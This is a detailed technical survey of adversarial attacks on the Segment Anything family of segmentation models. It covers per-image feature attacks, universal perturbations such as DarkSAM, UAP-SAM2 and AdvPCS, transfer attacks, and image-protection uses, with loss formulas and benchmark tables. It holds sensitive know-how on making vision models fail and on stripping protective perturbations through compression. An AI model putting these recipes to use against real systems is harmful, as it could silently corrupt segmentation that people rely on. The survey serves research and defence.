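The attack ran 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, against ViT-H. The quantitative test used 100 images from ADE20K, a human-annotated dataset. For each class in an image, one click was placed in the largest connected area, at the point farthest from its edge, unless that area was under 900 pixels. The attack had not used any of the resulting 589 clicks.

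The mIoU against the annotations fell from 0.599 without an attack to 0.167 at 1/255, 0.094 at 4/255 and 0.073 at 8/255. At 1/255, SAM kept 28% of its clean score, compared with 17% when Zhang, Qiao and colleagues attacked a known click at the same budget. The images and references differ, but keeping the click secret evidently gives SAM little protection from this attack.

Croce and Hein also tried prompts with up to four points on the object together with four on the background. In the examples they show, the extra points generally didn't restore the correct mask, especially at 8/255. With box prompts, the model often returned an almost empty mask or the part of the box outside the object. The attack also worked on SEEM, another promptable model, when they computed it on SEEM's own encoder, and it disrupted segmentation from text prompts at 1/255.

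The attack couldn't completely erase the background mask that SAM normally returns when prompted with a box around the entire image. In some images, masks of large areas of uniform colour also remained at 1/255.

SAM has an optional multi-crop mode, which encodes several crops of the image separately and combines their masks. In this mode, some perturbations that had worked well on the full image left several objects intact, mostly small ones. Croce and Hein suggest this happens because a crop contains only part of a perturbation whose pixels were meant to work together. They then computed the gradient on a random crop in 80% of the steps, with each side 30% to 90% of its original length. The resulting perturbation did more damage in multi-crop mode and slightly less in the standard mode.

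A large change in the features need not produce a wrong mask, which is a weakness of this approach. In the two-number example, a shift of $(0, 100)$ moves the features a long way but changes nothing for a prompt with weights $(2, 0)$. Another shift could raise the logits inside the object, which would also leave the mask unchanged. The attack works because the distortion is usually large enough to affect most prompts, but the loss does not ensure this.

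### Giving the features a false target

Lu and colleagues wanted perturbations that would also work on other models, so they pulled the image's features towards those of a different natural image. This changed the features on both the attacked model and another one, whereas only pushing them away from the original changed them on the attacked model but hardly at all on the other. Their explanation is that a real image's features are meaningful in both models, while a shift in an arbitrary direction is meaningless noise in the second.

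Their attack, Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation (UAD), creates the target image from the photograph itself. It uses a flow field, which assigns each pixel a direction and a distance to move, and assembles several warped versions into a patchwork $\hat I$. The loss for this stage has three parts:

$$\hat I^* = \arg\min_{\hat I}\ \text{SSIM}(\hat I, I) + \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_F L_F(\hat I,\, I+r')$$

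SSIM measures structural similarity, so minimizing it makes the target's shapes differ as much as possible from those in the original image $I$. The term $L_C$ keeps the warping smooth, because a target without natural shapes would guide the attack poorly. $L_F$, which is one minus the cosine similarity of two images' features, keeps the target close enough for a small perturbation to reach. The attack checks this with a quick trial perturbation $r'$, made in four steps.

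UAD then fixes the target and moves the real perturbation $r$ towards it and away from the original:

$$r^* = \arg\min_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ L_F(\hat I^*,\, I+r) - L_F(I,\, I+r)$$

The false target sometimes shows up in the model's output. When Lu and colleagues gave FastSAM the text prompt "Marble", it selected a piece of background where the warped image showed part of a statue.

Liu, Shen and Zhao (*Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model*, 2024) paint the target instead of warping it. They run SAM on the clean image to find all its regions, then replace each large region with a grid of randomly coloured blocks and each small one with a single coloured area that extends well beyond its edges. On an image 1,000 pixels high, for example, the blocks are 100 pixels wide, and a region counts as small if it covers no more than 10,000 pixels.

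Despite its name, the Region-Guided Attack (RGA) doesn't sample clicks in a region as the attack by Shen and colleagues does. It works on the encoder's features, like UAD. With $c$ for the coloured map and $T$ for a random shift, rotation and rescaling, it is meant to minimize

$$\cos\big(\phi(T(x+\delta)),\, \phi(x)\big) - \lambda \cos\big(\phi(T(x+\delta)),\, \phi(c)\big)$$

(Liu and colleagues write of maximizing this expression, which would do the opposite of what they describe.)

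The table compares these attacks at a perturbation limit of 8/255 with 40 steps. Every perturbation was computed on ViT-B, and the masks were scored against SA-1B's annotations. The attack in the second row pushes the image's features away from those of the original, while the one in the third row pulls them towards those of another photograph.

| Attack | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
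| Many clicks, as in *ATTACK-SAM* | 0.681 | 0.771 | 0.787 | 0.381 |
| Away from the original features | 0.635 | 0.751 | 0.774 | 0.377 |
| Towards another image | 0.611 | 0.707 | 0.729 | 0.326 |
| UAD | 0.515 | 0.661 | 0.690 | 0.288 |
| RGA | 0.266 | 0.286 | 0.310 | 0.053 |

UAD beats the older methods, but even on the model it attacked, more than half of the masks still had an IoU of at least 0.5. FastSAM scores poorly under every attack, which Lu and colleagues attribute to its training on only 2% of SAM's data. They don't report FastSAM's score on clean images, so it's unclear how much the perturbations contribute to its low scores.

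RGA appears far stronger, but Liu and colleagues probably copied the other attacks' scores from Lu and colleagues, since the two sets match to the second decimal. If Liu and colleagues prompted the models slightly differently, part of the gap between RGA and UAD would come from the prompting.

The coloured map also contributes less to RGA's success than the random transformations do. With the map and momentum (which smooths the gradient over successive steps) but no random transformations, RGA left an mIoU of 0.700 on ViT-L. Adding random shifts, rotations and rescaling lowered it to 0.334. The full attack reached 0.283, and removing the map raised that only to 0.320. The map did make the failures more complete, increasing the share of ViT-L masks with an IoU of 0.1 or less from 38% to 53%.

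Lu and colleagues had found that random resizing weakened UAD, raising the mIoU on ViT-L from 0.661 to 0.702. RGA also rotates and shifts the image, which may be why transforming the image helped RGA but hurt UAD.

Results for feature attacks in general disagree even more. Pushing features away from the original left an mIoU of 0.635 on ViT-B in this table, but only 0.073 on ViT-H in Croce and Hein's test, which used the same budget. Croce and Hein ran more steps, used a different distance, left out small areas and prompted with one well-placed click. Neither group ran the other's test, so the cause is uncertain. We can't conclude from the high scores on SA-1B that feature attacks fail, or from the low ones on ADE20K that they erase everything.

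### What each approach costs and misses

One can measure the compute these attacks use in passes through the encoder. By the estimate above, the ten steps in *ATTACK-SAM* with 400 clicks use less compute than about 50 passes. The attack by Croce and Hein uses 100 passes. UAD uses about 240, because it makes a four-step trial perturbation in each of 40 rounds of warping, updates the warping 40 times and then runs 40 final steps. The spectrum transform multiplies the compute for every step by the number of random copies.

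Sampling prompts is not especially slow. Its main problem is that the sample may not include the kind of prompt the user chooses. In examples from Lu and colleagues, perturbations made for points and boxes had little effect on text prompts, and a perturbation made for a text prompt had little effect on boxes. An attacker could add boxes and phrases to the sample but could not cover every possible phrase. Zhou and colleagues therefore use prompt mining, a search for suitable training prompts, in their attack on SAM 3.

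Feature attacks, which target the encoder, avoid this problem but give up control over the mask. They make more sense when the goal is to disrupt segmentation for every possible prompt. An attacker who must hide one car and leave the rest of the street scene intact is better off optimizing against a grid of clicks on the car.

Feature attacks also depend on the target model's encoder representing images in a similar way to the encoder used to craft the attack. UAD failed on SEEM, which Lu and colleagues attribute to SEEM's training with category labels. SEEM's features encode what an object is, while SAM was trained only to outline objects.

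### Protecting pictures from editing

People who perturb their own pictures never know which prompt someone else will use. Lu and colleagues want people to perturb their photographs and artwork before uploading them, so that nobody can cut out a face or a figure with one click. Croce and Hein also mention privacy as a possible benefit.

Protecting an image is harder than attacking a model, because the image's owner needs SAM to fail at every attempt, while an attacker may need only one failure. Someone who wants to cut out a figure can click again, draw a box, switch on the multi-crop mode or try a different model. By this standard, UAD's result on ViT-B is weak, and even RGA left 28% of the masks with an IoU above 0.5.

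Song, Luo and Wan (2025), in *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery*, use a perturbation to reveal editing instead of preventing it. They make SAM return nearly the same logit $C$ everywhere, so that it finds no boundaries in the picture:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\big(y_{ij}(x+\delta) - C\big)^2$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width. Additional terms concentrate the perturbation on edges and fine texture, where a simple attack had left visible outlines. If someone later replaces part of the picture, the new pixels lack the perturbation, so they stand out in SAM's logits.

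The prompt is not unknown in this arrangement, because whoever checks the picture also chooses the prompt. Song and colleagues always use a click in the top left corner. Their perturbation budget is 16/255, twice the usual limit, so the change is less certain to be invisible than in most attacks here.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result, measures how well the method marks the edited area. For five AI editing methods, F1 was between 0.954 and 0.973, about the same as for EditGuard, which hides a watermark in the image. On six older collections of forged photographs, F1 was only 0.31 to 0.81. A forger who has SAM could try to add a matching perturbation to the edited area, but the main experiments don't cover this.

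Any such protection has to survive uploading, because websites compress images and often shrink them, and both operations remove fine detail. For instance, if neighbouring pixels change by +8 and −8 in a checkerboard pattern, halving the image's width and height by averaging 2×2 blocks of pixels cancels the change.

There is little evidence on whether perturbations against SAM survive image processing. Song and colleagues report that F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.945 after "random" degradation, but they don't describe the degradation in the main text. The experiments with UAD don't include the compression and resizing of an ordinary upload. Liu and colleagues show a few images on which RGA, with a budget of 4/255, disrupted Meta's online demo, so at least those perturbations survived whatever processing the service applied.

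Research on protecting images from AI generators shows the problem more clearly, although it doesn't concern SAM. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) tested PhotoGuard, which adds a perturbation to stop a generator from producing a realistic edit. Saving the protected image as a JPEG at 75% to 85% quality removed enough of the perturbation to make stable edits possible again. An editor can apply this mild compression in seconds, and a website may apply it without anyone intending to defeat the protection.

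Owners can prepare for this with Expectation over Transformation, which attackers also use for printed patches. *VETO* (2026), another method against AI editing, can compute each update from the original view and from randomly cropped, resized, rotated and compressed copies. This version protected images better than plain *VETO* after each of these operations, including JPEG compression at quality 71, and after compression followed by resizing. RGA's random shifts, rotations and rescaling may give it some of the same resilience, but they don't include compression.

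## One perturbation for many images, from SAM to SAM 3

An attacker can disrupt SAM on thousands of photographs with a single universal perturbation, a fixed pattern of small pixel changes computed once and then added to any image. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers in 2017. On a promptable model, the pattern has to work for prompts the attacker has never seen as well as for new images.

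Such attacks exist for all three generations of the model: SAM Meets UAP and DarkSAM against SAM, UAP-SAM2 against SAM 2, and AdvPCS against SAM 3. Ziqi Zhou is the first author of the DarkSAM, UAP-SAM2 and AdvPCS papers, so many of the published comparisons come from one group. These papers give mIoU in percent, so 59.9% here corresponds to 0.599 in the sections above.

### Why many images are harder than one

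Let $g_{ik}$ be the gradient of the loss for image $i$ at colour value $k$. By the linear estimate used for FGSM, an attacker who treats each of $n$ images separately raises the loss by the amount on the left on average. An attacker who must use the same perturbation on all of them can achieve only the amount on the right, where $\bar g_k$ is the mean gradient over the images:

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_k |g_{ik}| \;\ge\; \varepsilon \sum_k |\bar g_k|$$

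Suppose brightening one pixel harms the mask in a photograph of a dog but improves it in a photograph of a street. An attack on either image alone can use that pixel, but in a universal attack the two effects largely cancel. If the signs of the gradients were random and independent across 100 images, the right-hand side would be about a tenth of the left, and that tenth would come from fitting the training images and wouldn't help on new ones. A universal perturbation therefore depends on directions that harm the masks in most images.

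Croce and Hein measured the difference on SAM with their attack on the encoder's features. To make the universal perturbation, they drew 10 of 100 training images at every step, scaled the images' gradients to equal length so that no image dominated, and summed them. They tested this perturbation on the ADE20K images from their single-image attack, none of which they had used in training.

| Perturbation | None | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
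|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for each image | 59.9% | 16.7% | 11.6% | 9.4% | 7.3% |
| Universal | 59.9% | 59.0% | 45.1% | 20.1% | 11.2% |

At 1/255 the universal perturbation is almost harmless, while the tailored ones remove most of the overlap. At 8/255 the two differ by only four percentage points. The universal perturbation took 1,000 gradient computations (100 steps, each on 10 images), while each tailored one took 100, so the universal attack needs less computation once the attacker has more than ten images.

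### SAM Meets UAP: the perturbation as the anchor

In *SAM Meets UAP*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first adapted the mask-removal attack from *ATTACK-SAM* by switching to a different training image at every step, with a budget of 10/255. On 100 unseen images from SA-1B, with random clicks as prompts and SAM's masks for the clean images as the reference, the mIoU was still 59.5%, compared with 87.0% under random noise of the same strength. When they attacked the same image at every step, its mIoU fell to 0.0%.

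They attributed the failure to the changing target, since every new image comes with a different mask to destroy. Their alternative (first published in 2023) uses contrastive learning, a technique for training a network to give similar features to related inputs and different features to unrelated ones. Here the network stays fixed and the perturbation changes. The method compares three kinds of features from SAM's encoder:

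- $q$, the features of the perturbation fed in by itself, called the anchor.
- $k_+$, the features of the perturbation added to a natural image.
- $k_1, \dots, k_K$, the features of $K$ unaltered natural images, computed once and stored.

With all features scaled to length 1, so that a product of two equals their cosine similarity, the attacker minimizes

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_+/\tau}}{e^{\,q\cdot k_+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\tau}}$$

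The loss is small when the encoder's features for the perturbation alone are similar to those for the perturbed image and different from those for natural images. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. For example, if the perturbation has a similarity of 0.87 to the perturbed image and 0.34 to each of 100 natural images, and $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction is about 0.67 and the loss about 0.40. The formula contains no prompt or mask, so the perturbation isn't tied to any type of prompt.

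This lowered the mIoU on unseen images to 15.0%. Combining the perturbation with natural images was essential. When Han and colleagues created $k_+$ by cropping and resizing the perturbation instead, the mIoU was 85.1%, no better than random noise, and with a colour shift it was 61.6%. The mIoU also depended on the number of stored images, at 38.9% with one and 19.9% with ten.

The similarities in the example above are the averages that Han and colleagues measured after training. They also found that, to SAM's encoder, an attacked image was less similar to its original (0.40) than two random photographs were to each other (0.55).

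In the examples Han and colleagues show, masks shrank when the prompt was a click and grew when it was a box. The averages for adversarial patches suggested the same difference at the smallest patch size. The researchers have no firm explanation, but suggest that the perturbation makes the object and its surroundings produce similar scores. Given a click, SAM would then tend towards the larger unmasked area, while a box would encourage it to fill the box's interior.

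Their explanation for why the obvious route fails is less convincing. Croce and Hein's universal attack also works from the training images and switches images at every step, yet it left only 11.2% at a smaller budget. The references differ, but the gap suggests that switching images doesn't by itself make an attack fail. Averaging over ten images per step, or attacking features instead of one mask, may be enough to overcome the problem.

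### DarkSAM: many prompts merged into one target

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024), in *DarkSAM*, kept masks as the target but made the target less dependent on a single prompt. For each training image, they gave SAM ten random clicks or boxes and merged the resulting masks into one foreground region $F$, which roughly covers the main objects. They call this the shadow target. The spatial loss then pushes the logits inside $F$ below zero and those outside above it:

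$$J_{\text{spatial}} = \frac{1}{HW}\Big[\sum_{(i,j)\in F}(y_{ij}+1)^2 + \sum_{(i,j)\notin F}(y_{ij}-1)^2\Big]$$

Minimizing this loss would invert the masks, although the example images mostly show empty ones. Both count as near-total failure under mIoU. The attack worked best with ten prompts and weakened with more. Zhou and colleagues suspect that too many random points add redundant regions to the target.

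They added a frequency loss because earlier work had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse part $\phi$ and a finely detailed part $\psi$. The loss keeps the coarse part of the attacked image close to the original and drives the fine part away from it:

$$J_{\text{freq}} = \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|^2 - \mu\,\|\psi(x+\delta)-\psi(x)\|^2$$

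The wavelet transform is linear, so $\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)=\phi(\delta)$, and the same holds for $\psi$. The photograph therefore cancels out of the loss, except where a colour value hits the limit of 0 or 255. The loss favours perturbations with fine detail, whatever the picture contains, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as distorting the image's texture. In their tests, the loss improved results on new datasets.

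They trained each perturbation on 100 images from one of four datasets, with a budget of 10/255, and tested it on 2,000 images from each dataset, using the same type of prompt for training and testing. They attacked SAM with its smallest encoder, ViT-B, and compared its masks with the datasets' annotations. The table averages their results over the four test sets.

| Training images | Clicks | Boxes |
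|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.0% | 76.9% |
| ADE20K (varied scenes) | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| MS-COCO (everyday objects) | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| SA-1B (SAM's training data) | 0.3% | 14.6% |

A universal perturbation trained only on street scenes works less well on other kinds of images. The one trained on Cityscapes lowered the score with click prompts to 0.07% on other street scenes, but only to 22% on MS-COCO and SA-1B. One hundred varied training images seem to be enough, and they don't need to resemble the victim's images.

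Zhou and colleagues describe the attack as working regardless of the prompt, which is only partly true. Perturbations trained with boxes still worked well against clicks, leaving an average of about 9%, but those trained with clicks left about 40% when the user drew a box. Training with five clicks and five boxes solved the problem, leaving 0.9% with clicks and 1.5% with boxes on ADE20K.

The larger ViT-L encoder was harder to attack. With training and testing on ADE20K and clicks as prompts, mIoU fell by 43.5 percentage points for ViT-L and 65.0 for ViT-B. Encoder size had made almost no difference when Zhang, Qiao and colleagues attacked each image separately. A larger encoder may have fewer weaknesses common to all images, or the method's settings may have suited ViT-B better.

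### What protects SAM 2

In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou's group tested DarkSAM and other attacks on video before building their own for SAM 2. With perturbations limited to 10/255, DarkSAM reduced the original SAM's segmentation score by 98% relative to its clean value, but SAM 2's by only 22%.

They attribute this to SAM 2's memory of earlier frames and its continued use of the first frame's prompt. To test the role of the prompt, they optimized a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame of a video and added it to all the others. Even at 32/255 it did little damage. They then attacked one frame in the middle of a video. SAM 2 still outlined the object well, because the memory held clean features from the preceding frames. When they corrupted those earlier frames, the current frame's mask got noticeably worse.

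Memory can explain only part of SAM 2's resistance, though. Under DarkSAM, SAM 2's average mIoU was 60.6% with clicks on still images, where it has no earlier frames to draw on, and 58.8% on videos. If memory were the main protection, the attack should have been much stronger on still images. Zhou's group also mentions SAM 2's newer architecture and more varied training data, and these results suggest that such differences matter at least as much.

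### UAP-SAM2: disrupting the link between frames

Their attack, UAP-SAM2, divides each training frame into 256 regions and places one random prompt in each. It combines three losses. One pushes the object's logits towards the background. Another moves each frame's features away from an average over randomly altered copies of that frame and towards the features of frames from other videos. The third makes the features of consecutive attacked frames differ. With $\phi$ now standing for the image encoder and $\tilde x_i$ for the attacked frame $i$, the attacker minimizes

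$$J_{\text{memory}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \cos\big(\phi(\tilde x_{i+1}),\, \phi(\tilde x_i)\big)$$

(The published formula has a minus sign, so minimizing it would make the frames more alike.) Because the attacker adds the same pattern to two nearly identical frames, the attack can succeed only by making the encoder react strongly to the small differences between them. SAM 2's stored features then no longer match the current frame. In the group's measurements, each frame's similarity to both the previous frame and the first frame declined as the video went on.

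The UAP-SAM2 perturbation was trained for 10 passes over the data with a budget of 10/255, and tested on 100 videos of 15 frames from each of YouTube-VOS, DAVIS and MOSE. Without an attack, SAM 2 scored above 76% on average over videos and still images. UAP-SAM2 lowered the score of the smallest SAM 2 model, prompted with clicks, to 37.7% on videos and 42.0% on still images. The next-best attack on video, the general-purpose method UAPGD, lowered it to 49.0%.

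UAP-SAM2 is therefore the strongest of these attacks on SAM 2, but it is far from making objects disappear, despite the paper's title. A version that tailors the perturbation to each input did worse on video, leaving 44.5%, although its budget was only 8/255. Since a tailored attack can always match a universal one at the same budget, this version probably fell well short of the best possible perturbation. SAM 2 may be less robust to tailored attacks than this test suggests.

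### AdvPCS: making SAM 3 miss the concept

Zhou and colleagues designed AdvPCS, published in September 2026, to attack SAM 3. They had noticed that when older attacks lowered SAM 3's segmentation scores, the detector's confidence that the object was present also fell. This pattern gave them a reason to attack the confidence directly, although they had compared only three attacks, and a damaged image could lower both numbers without one causing the other.

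At each stage of training, AdvPCS looks for the prompts that resist the current perturbation most:

1. For text, a language model (GPT-5.4, for example) rewrites the phrase into several with similar meanings.
2. For clicks, the method considers a point on the left of the object, one in the centre and one on the right.
3. For boxes, it considers the object's normal bounding box and versions enlarged by 15% and 30%.
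4. From each group it keeps the prompt that gives the detector the highest confidence, and it updates the perturbation against the three chosen prompts together.

The reasoning is that a perturbation that defeats the hardest prompt will probably defeat the easier ones. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{p}\ \text{agreement}\big(f(x+\delta,\,p),\,y\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct mask. The search covers only a handful of candidates, so it can't guarantee that a user won't find a harder prompt.

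With $r$ for the logit of the presence score (the global logit) and $z$ for those of the individual detections (the local logits), the attack then minimizes

$$\sum_{j}(r^{j}-t)^2 \;+\; \sum_{j}\lambda_j\,\|z^{j}-t\|^2, \qquad t=\log\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx -4.6$$

Here $j$ runs over text, click and box, and $\lambda_j$ is 5 for boxes and 1 for the others, because boxes proved hardest to attack. The target $t$ corresponds to a probability of 1%, so a detection that reached both targets would have a final score of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Another term keeps the local probabilities for the three prompts close together, so that the perturbation doesn't specialize in one type of prompt.

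Like the unclipped loss in *ATTACK-SAM*, this loss raises logits that are already low enough, such as a local logit of −8. Most of SAM 3's 200 queries match nothing in a typical image, so raising their logits could waste part of the perturbation's effect. Zhou and colleagues don't report trying a clipped version.

Attacking the global and local scores together does seem to work better than attacking either alone. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, which described a rival attack in August 2026, lowered SAM 3's mask AP from 59.43 to 18.73 by targeting the product of both scores. AP fell only to 37.45 when the attack targeted just the individual queries, and suppressing only the presence score had almost no effect.

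For video, AdvPCS also attacks the memory. SAM 3's tracker stores features of each frame and an object pointer, a short summary of the object it is following. Let $\Delta m_i$ and $\Delta o_i$ be the changes in these from one frame to the next. The attack minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(\Delta o_i^{\text{adv}},\Delta o_i^{\text{clean}}\big)+\cos\big(\Delta m_i^{\text{adv}},\Delta m_i^{\text{clean}}\big)\Big]$$

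UAP-SAM2 makes neighbouring attacked frames differ, but the direction of the difference does not matter. AdvPCS instead tries to make each change between frames the reverse of the corresponding change in the clean video. For instance, if the clean memory shifts to follow a dog turning its head, the attack tries to shift the memory the opposite way, and the error can build up over the following frames.

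### Results on SAM 3

Zhou and colleagues trained AdvPCS only on Meta's SA-Co dataset, using 100 videos of 15 frames for the video attack and 1,500 frames for the image attack. They made 15 passes over the data with a perturbation budget of 10/255. The table shows SAM 3's mIoU before and after the attack.

| Dataset and prompt | Video: clean | Video: attacked | Images: clean | Images: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
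| SA-Co, text | 68.5% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 0.1% |
| YouTube-VOS, click | 85.3% | 6.3% | 74.2% | 0.1% |
| YouTube-VOS, box | 88.3% | 39.6% | 88.2% | 4.2% |
| MOSE, click | 69.1% | 8.2% | 78.9% | 0.8% |
| MOSE, box | 75.2% | 25.2% | 86.5% | 8.0% |
| DAVIS, click | 69.7% | 7.9% | 68.2% | 0.3% |
| DAVIS, box | 88.1% | 41.1% | 88.0% | 4.0% |
| Average | 77.7% | 18.3% | 81.7% | 2.5% |

Text prompts fail completely. SAM 3.1 does hardly better, with text scores of 1.3% on video and 0.6% on images. These results come from the same dataset used to train the perturbation, and the paper doesn't specify whether the test excluded the training videos. The results with clicks and boxes come from other datasets, so they are better evidence that the perturbation works on new data.

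The attack is weakest against box prompts in video, where SAM 3 keeps almost half of its clean score on YouTube-VOS and DAVIS. The box's extra information about the object's extent may help, and so may the fixed presence score for prompts that mark one particular object. The fixed score can't be the whole reason, because it also applies to clicks, which fail almost as badly as text. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how clicks and boxes reach the global logit that their loss suppresses.

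With a box prompt, the attack leaves a quarter to two fifths of the overlap on videos but only 4 to 8% on still images. This gap is also puzzling, because a box on the first frame of a video should work much like a box on a still image. Once the first mask has failed, the tracker has little to follow, and every later frame is perturbed too. The researchers trained separate perturbations for video and images, so perhaps the video version does less damage to a single frame because it also has to disrupt the memory. SAM 3 may also process a box differently in the two tests. Running the image perturbation on the videos would show whether it is the better attack on both.

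Extra clicks help the user somewhat. Averaged over the three video datasets, mIoU under attack was 7.5% with one click, 15.7% with two and 20.6% with four. A fifth click brought no further improvement, while the clean mIoU with five clicks was 83.4%.

### Preprocessing and pruning

Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of weakening AdvPCS. First, they altered the attacked images with spatter, which imitates drops on a lens, and with stronger or weaker colour saturation, each at up to five levels of severity. On SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, mIoU stayed below 15% for attacked images and dropped from about 70% to about 40% for clean ones. Second, they pruned the models by removing some of their weights. With 60% removed, mIoU fell from about 70% to below 5% for clean images and stayed near zero for attacked ones.

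Neither test provides much evidence about serious defences. A model that scores under 5% on clean images is useless even without an attack. Spatter covers parts of the picture, and a saturation change alters colours everywhere, but neither is designed to remove a faint, detailed pattern. JPEG compression, blurring and resizing do remove fine detail, but none of the four papers reports testing them. The tests of UAP-SAM2 used the same corruptions and pruning, and those of DarkSAM used changes in contrast and brightness. DarkSAM might be particularly vulnerable to compression because of its emphasis on fine detail.

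### How much the comparison proves

Zhou and colleagues compared AdvPCS with earlier attacks by adapting each one to produce a single perturbation for all images, with the same budget and optimization settings. The table shows averages over the same seven combinations of dataset and prompt.

| Attack on SAM 3 | Video | Images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 81.7% |
| DarkSAM | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| *ATTACK-SAM* | 72.9% | 70.2% |
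| Region-level attack (Shen and colleagues) | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| UAD | 32.3% | 27.2% |
| UAP-SAM2 | 29.8% | 11.6% |
| AdvPCS | 18.3% | 2.5% |

DarkSAM and UAP-SAM2 were designed as universal attacks, and the group that developed them ran this test, so it knew how to use them well. *ATTACK-SAM*, UAD and the region-level attack were designed for one image at a time, and their results as universal attacks depend much on how they are converted. Han and colleagues' conversion of *ATTACK-SAM* lowered SAM's mIoU on SA-1B by 40% of its clean value, while the conversion in the DarkSAM comparison lowered it by only 12% with the same dataset, budget and type of prompt. The reference masks differ, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

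*Universal Concept Disruption* independently tested the rival attacks on SAM 3 and got different results. The converted UAP-SAM2 lowered the mask AP only from 59.43 to 56.82, the region-level attack lowered it to 58.46, and DarkSAM had no effect. The test used a budget of 8/255 instead of 10/255, and AP is a different measure from mIoU, but the length of training differed far more. The test made 200 updates, two on each of 100 images. Zhou and colleagues made about 22,500 for the image attack, passing over 1,500 frames 15 times, one frame at a time. Methods that improve slowly would look much weaker after only 200 updates.

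The same test included GRAT, an attack Zhou and colleagues left out. GRAT lowered the AP to 21.76, close to the new method's 18.73. AdvPCS's lead over the best available alternative may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. Neither group has tested the other's attack, so it isn't clear which is stronger.

The large drop on SAM 3 is more certain than the ranking, because two groups found one using different methods. Both used SAM 3's open weights to train their attacks and then tested them on SAM 3. Zhou and colleagues caution that AdvPCS may not transfer to SAM and SAM 2, which lack the presence prediction it targets.

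### Using a universal perturbation or a patch

An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation or a universal patch in advance and reuse it on any number of images. *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (2021) points out that universal perturbations suit real-time attacks for this reason. Applying a perturbation takes one addition per colour value, which is fast enough for live video.

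Han and colleagues' perturbation is most closely comparable in strength, among the available results, to the patches that Zhang, Qiao and colleagues trained. Both were tested with click prompts on 100 images from SA-1B, using SAM's own clean masks as the reference. The perturbation left an mIoU of 15.0% at 10/255, and a patch covering 0.5% of the image left 5.4%. The images and encoder may have differed, so these results don't establish that patches are stronger, but they do show no obvious loss of effectiveness from using a visible square.

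The main practical difference is the access an attacker needs. A universal perturbation has to be added to every pixel of the digital image, so the attacker must be able to modify the file or the video stream between the camera and the model. Someone who uploads their own pictures or has tampered with a camera app or server can do that. A person standing in front of the camera would need a printed patch instead, which nobody has shown to work against SAM.

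A universal perturbation also has to line up with the model's pixel grid. DarkSAM, UAP-SAM2 and AdvPCS resize the images to the model's input size in their experiments, so the pattern fits exactly. A 1,024×1,024 pattern doesn't fit a 4,000×3,000 photograph. Croce and Hein solved this by stretching the pattern to the size of each image, which in this example turns each of its values into a block of roughly 4×3 pixels. The model's resizing should then shrink the blocks back to something close to the original pattern. But SAM and SAM 3 resize photographs differently, so the attacker has to know which model will receive the file. If the user crops the picture first, the pattern no longer lines up, and these experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain.

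## Attacks on models the attacker cannot open

A hospital supplier that has retrained SAM on its own scans will probably keep the new weights private. An attacker can still send the model many altered images and learn from its outputs, but Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* that this takes thousands of requests, which makes it slow and conspicuous. The other option is transfer, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on an open model, called the surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the target.

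The two models don't have to be very similar for this to work. Let $g$ be the surrogate's gradient and $g'$ the target's. By the linear estimate used for FGSM, a perturbation computed on the surrogate raises the target's loss by

$$\varepsilon\sum_k g'_k\,\text{sign}(g_k)$$

Suppose all entries of $g'$ have the same size and the signs of the two gradients match for a share $q$ of the colour values. The attack then shifts the logit by $2q-1$ times as much as it would with the target's own gradient. In the earlier example, moving 3.1 million values by eight levels shifted one pixel's logit by about 25. If only 55% of the signs matched, the shift would be about 2.5, enough to remove a pixel that SAM had included with a logit of 2.

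### From a classifier to SAM

In *ATTACK-SAM*, Zhang and colleagues used an image classifier, a Vision Transformer, as the surrogate. They computed a perturbation on it, then gave the altered photograph to SAM with many different clicks. Several masks disappeared, but many remained. They had expected only partial success because a classifier labels what is in a picture, while SAM outlines it.

The test consists of one example image without a score, so it shows that some transfer is possible but not how much. Random noise of the same strength might also have removed a few masks, but the test doesn't include that comparison.

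### Copying the features of another image

In *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) tried to make SAM respond to any click on the attacked photograph with the mask it would return for the same click on a second photograph, the target image. They measured success by how much the returned mask overlapped with the target image's mask, so a higher mIoU means a stronger attack in this study.

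They first optimized the mask itself over 100 clicks, which gave an mIoU of 57.6% on those clicks and 47.0% on new ones. They then ignored the clicks and made the encoder's features resemble those of the target image $x_t$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2$$

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack raised the mIoU to 75.7% on ViT-B, the encoder it targeted. The mIoU for the same images was only 26.4% on ViT-L and 22.8% on ViT-H.

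Zheng and colleagues suspected that the copied features were too weak to survive a change of model. To measure their strength, they added the attacked image to a random "competition" image and checked which of the two determined the features of the mixture:

$$fd = \cos(f_{\text{adv}}, f_{\text{mix}}) - \cos(f_{\text{com}}, f_{\text{mix}})$$

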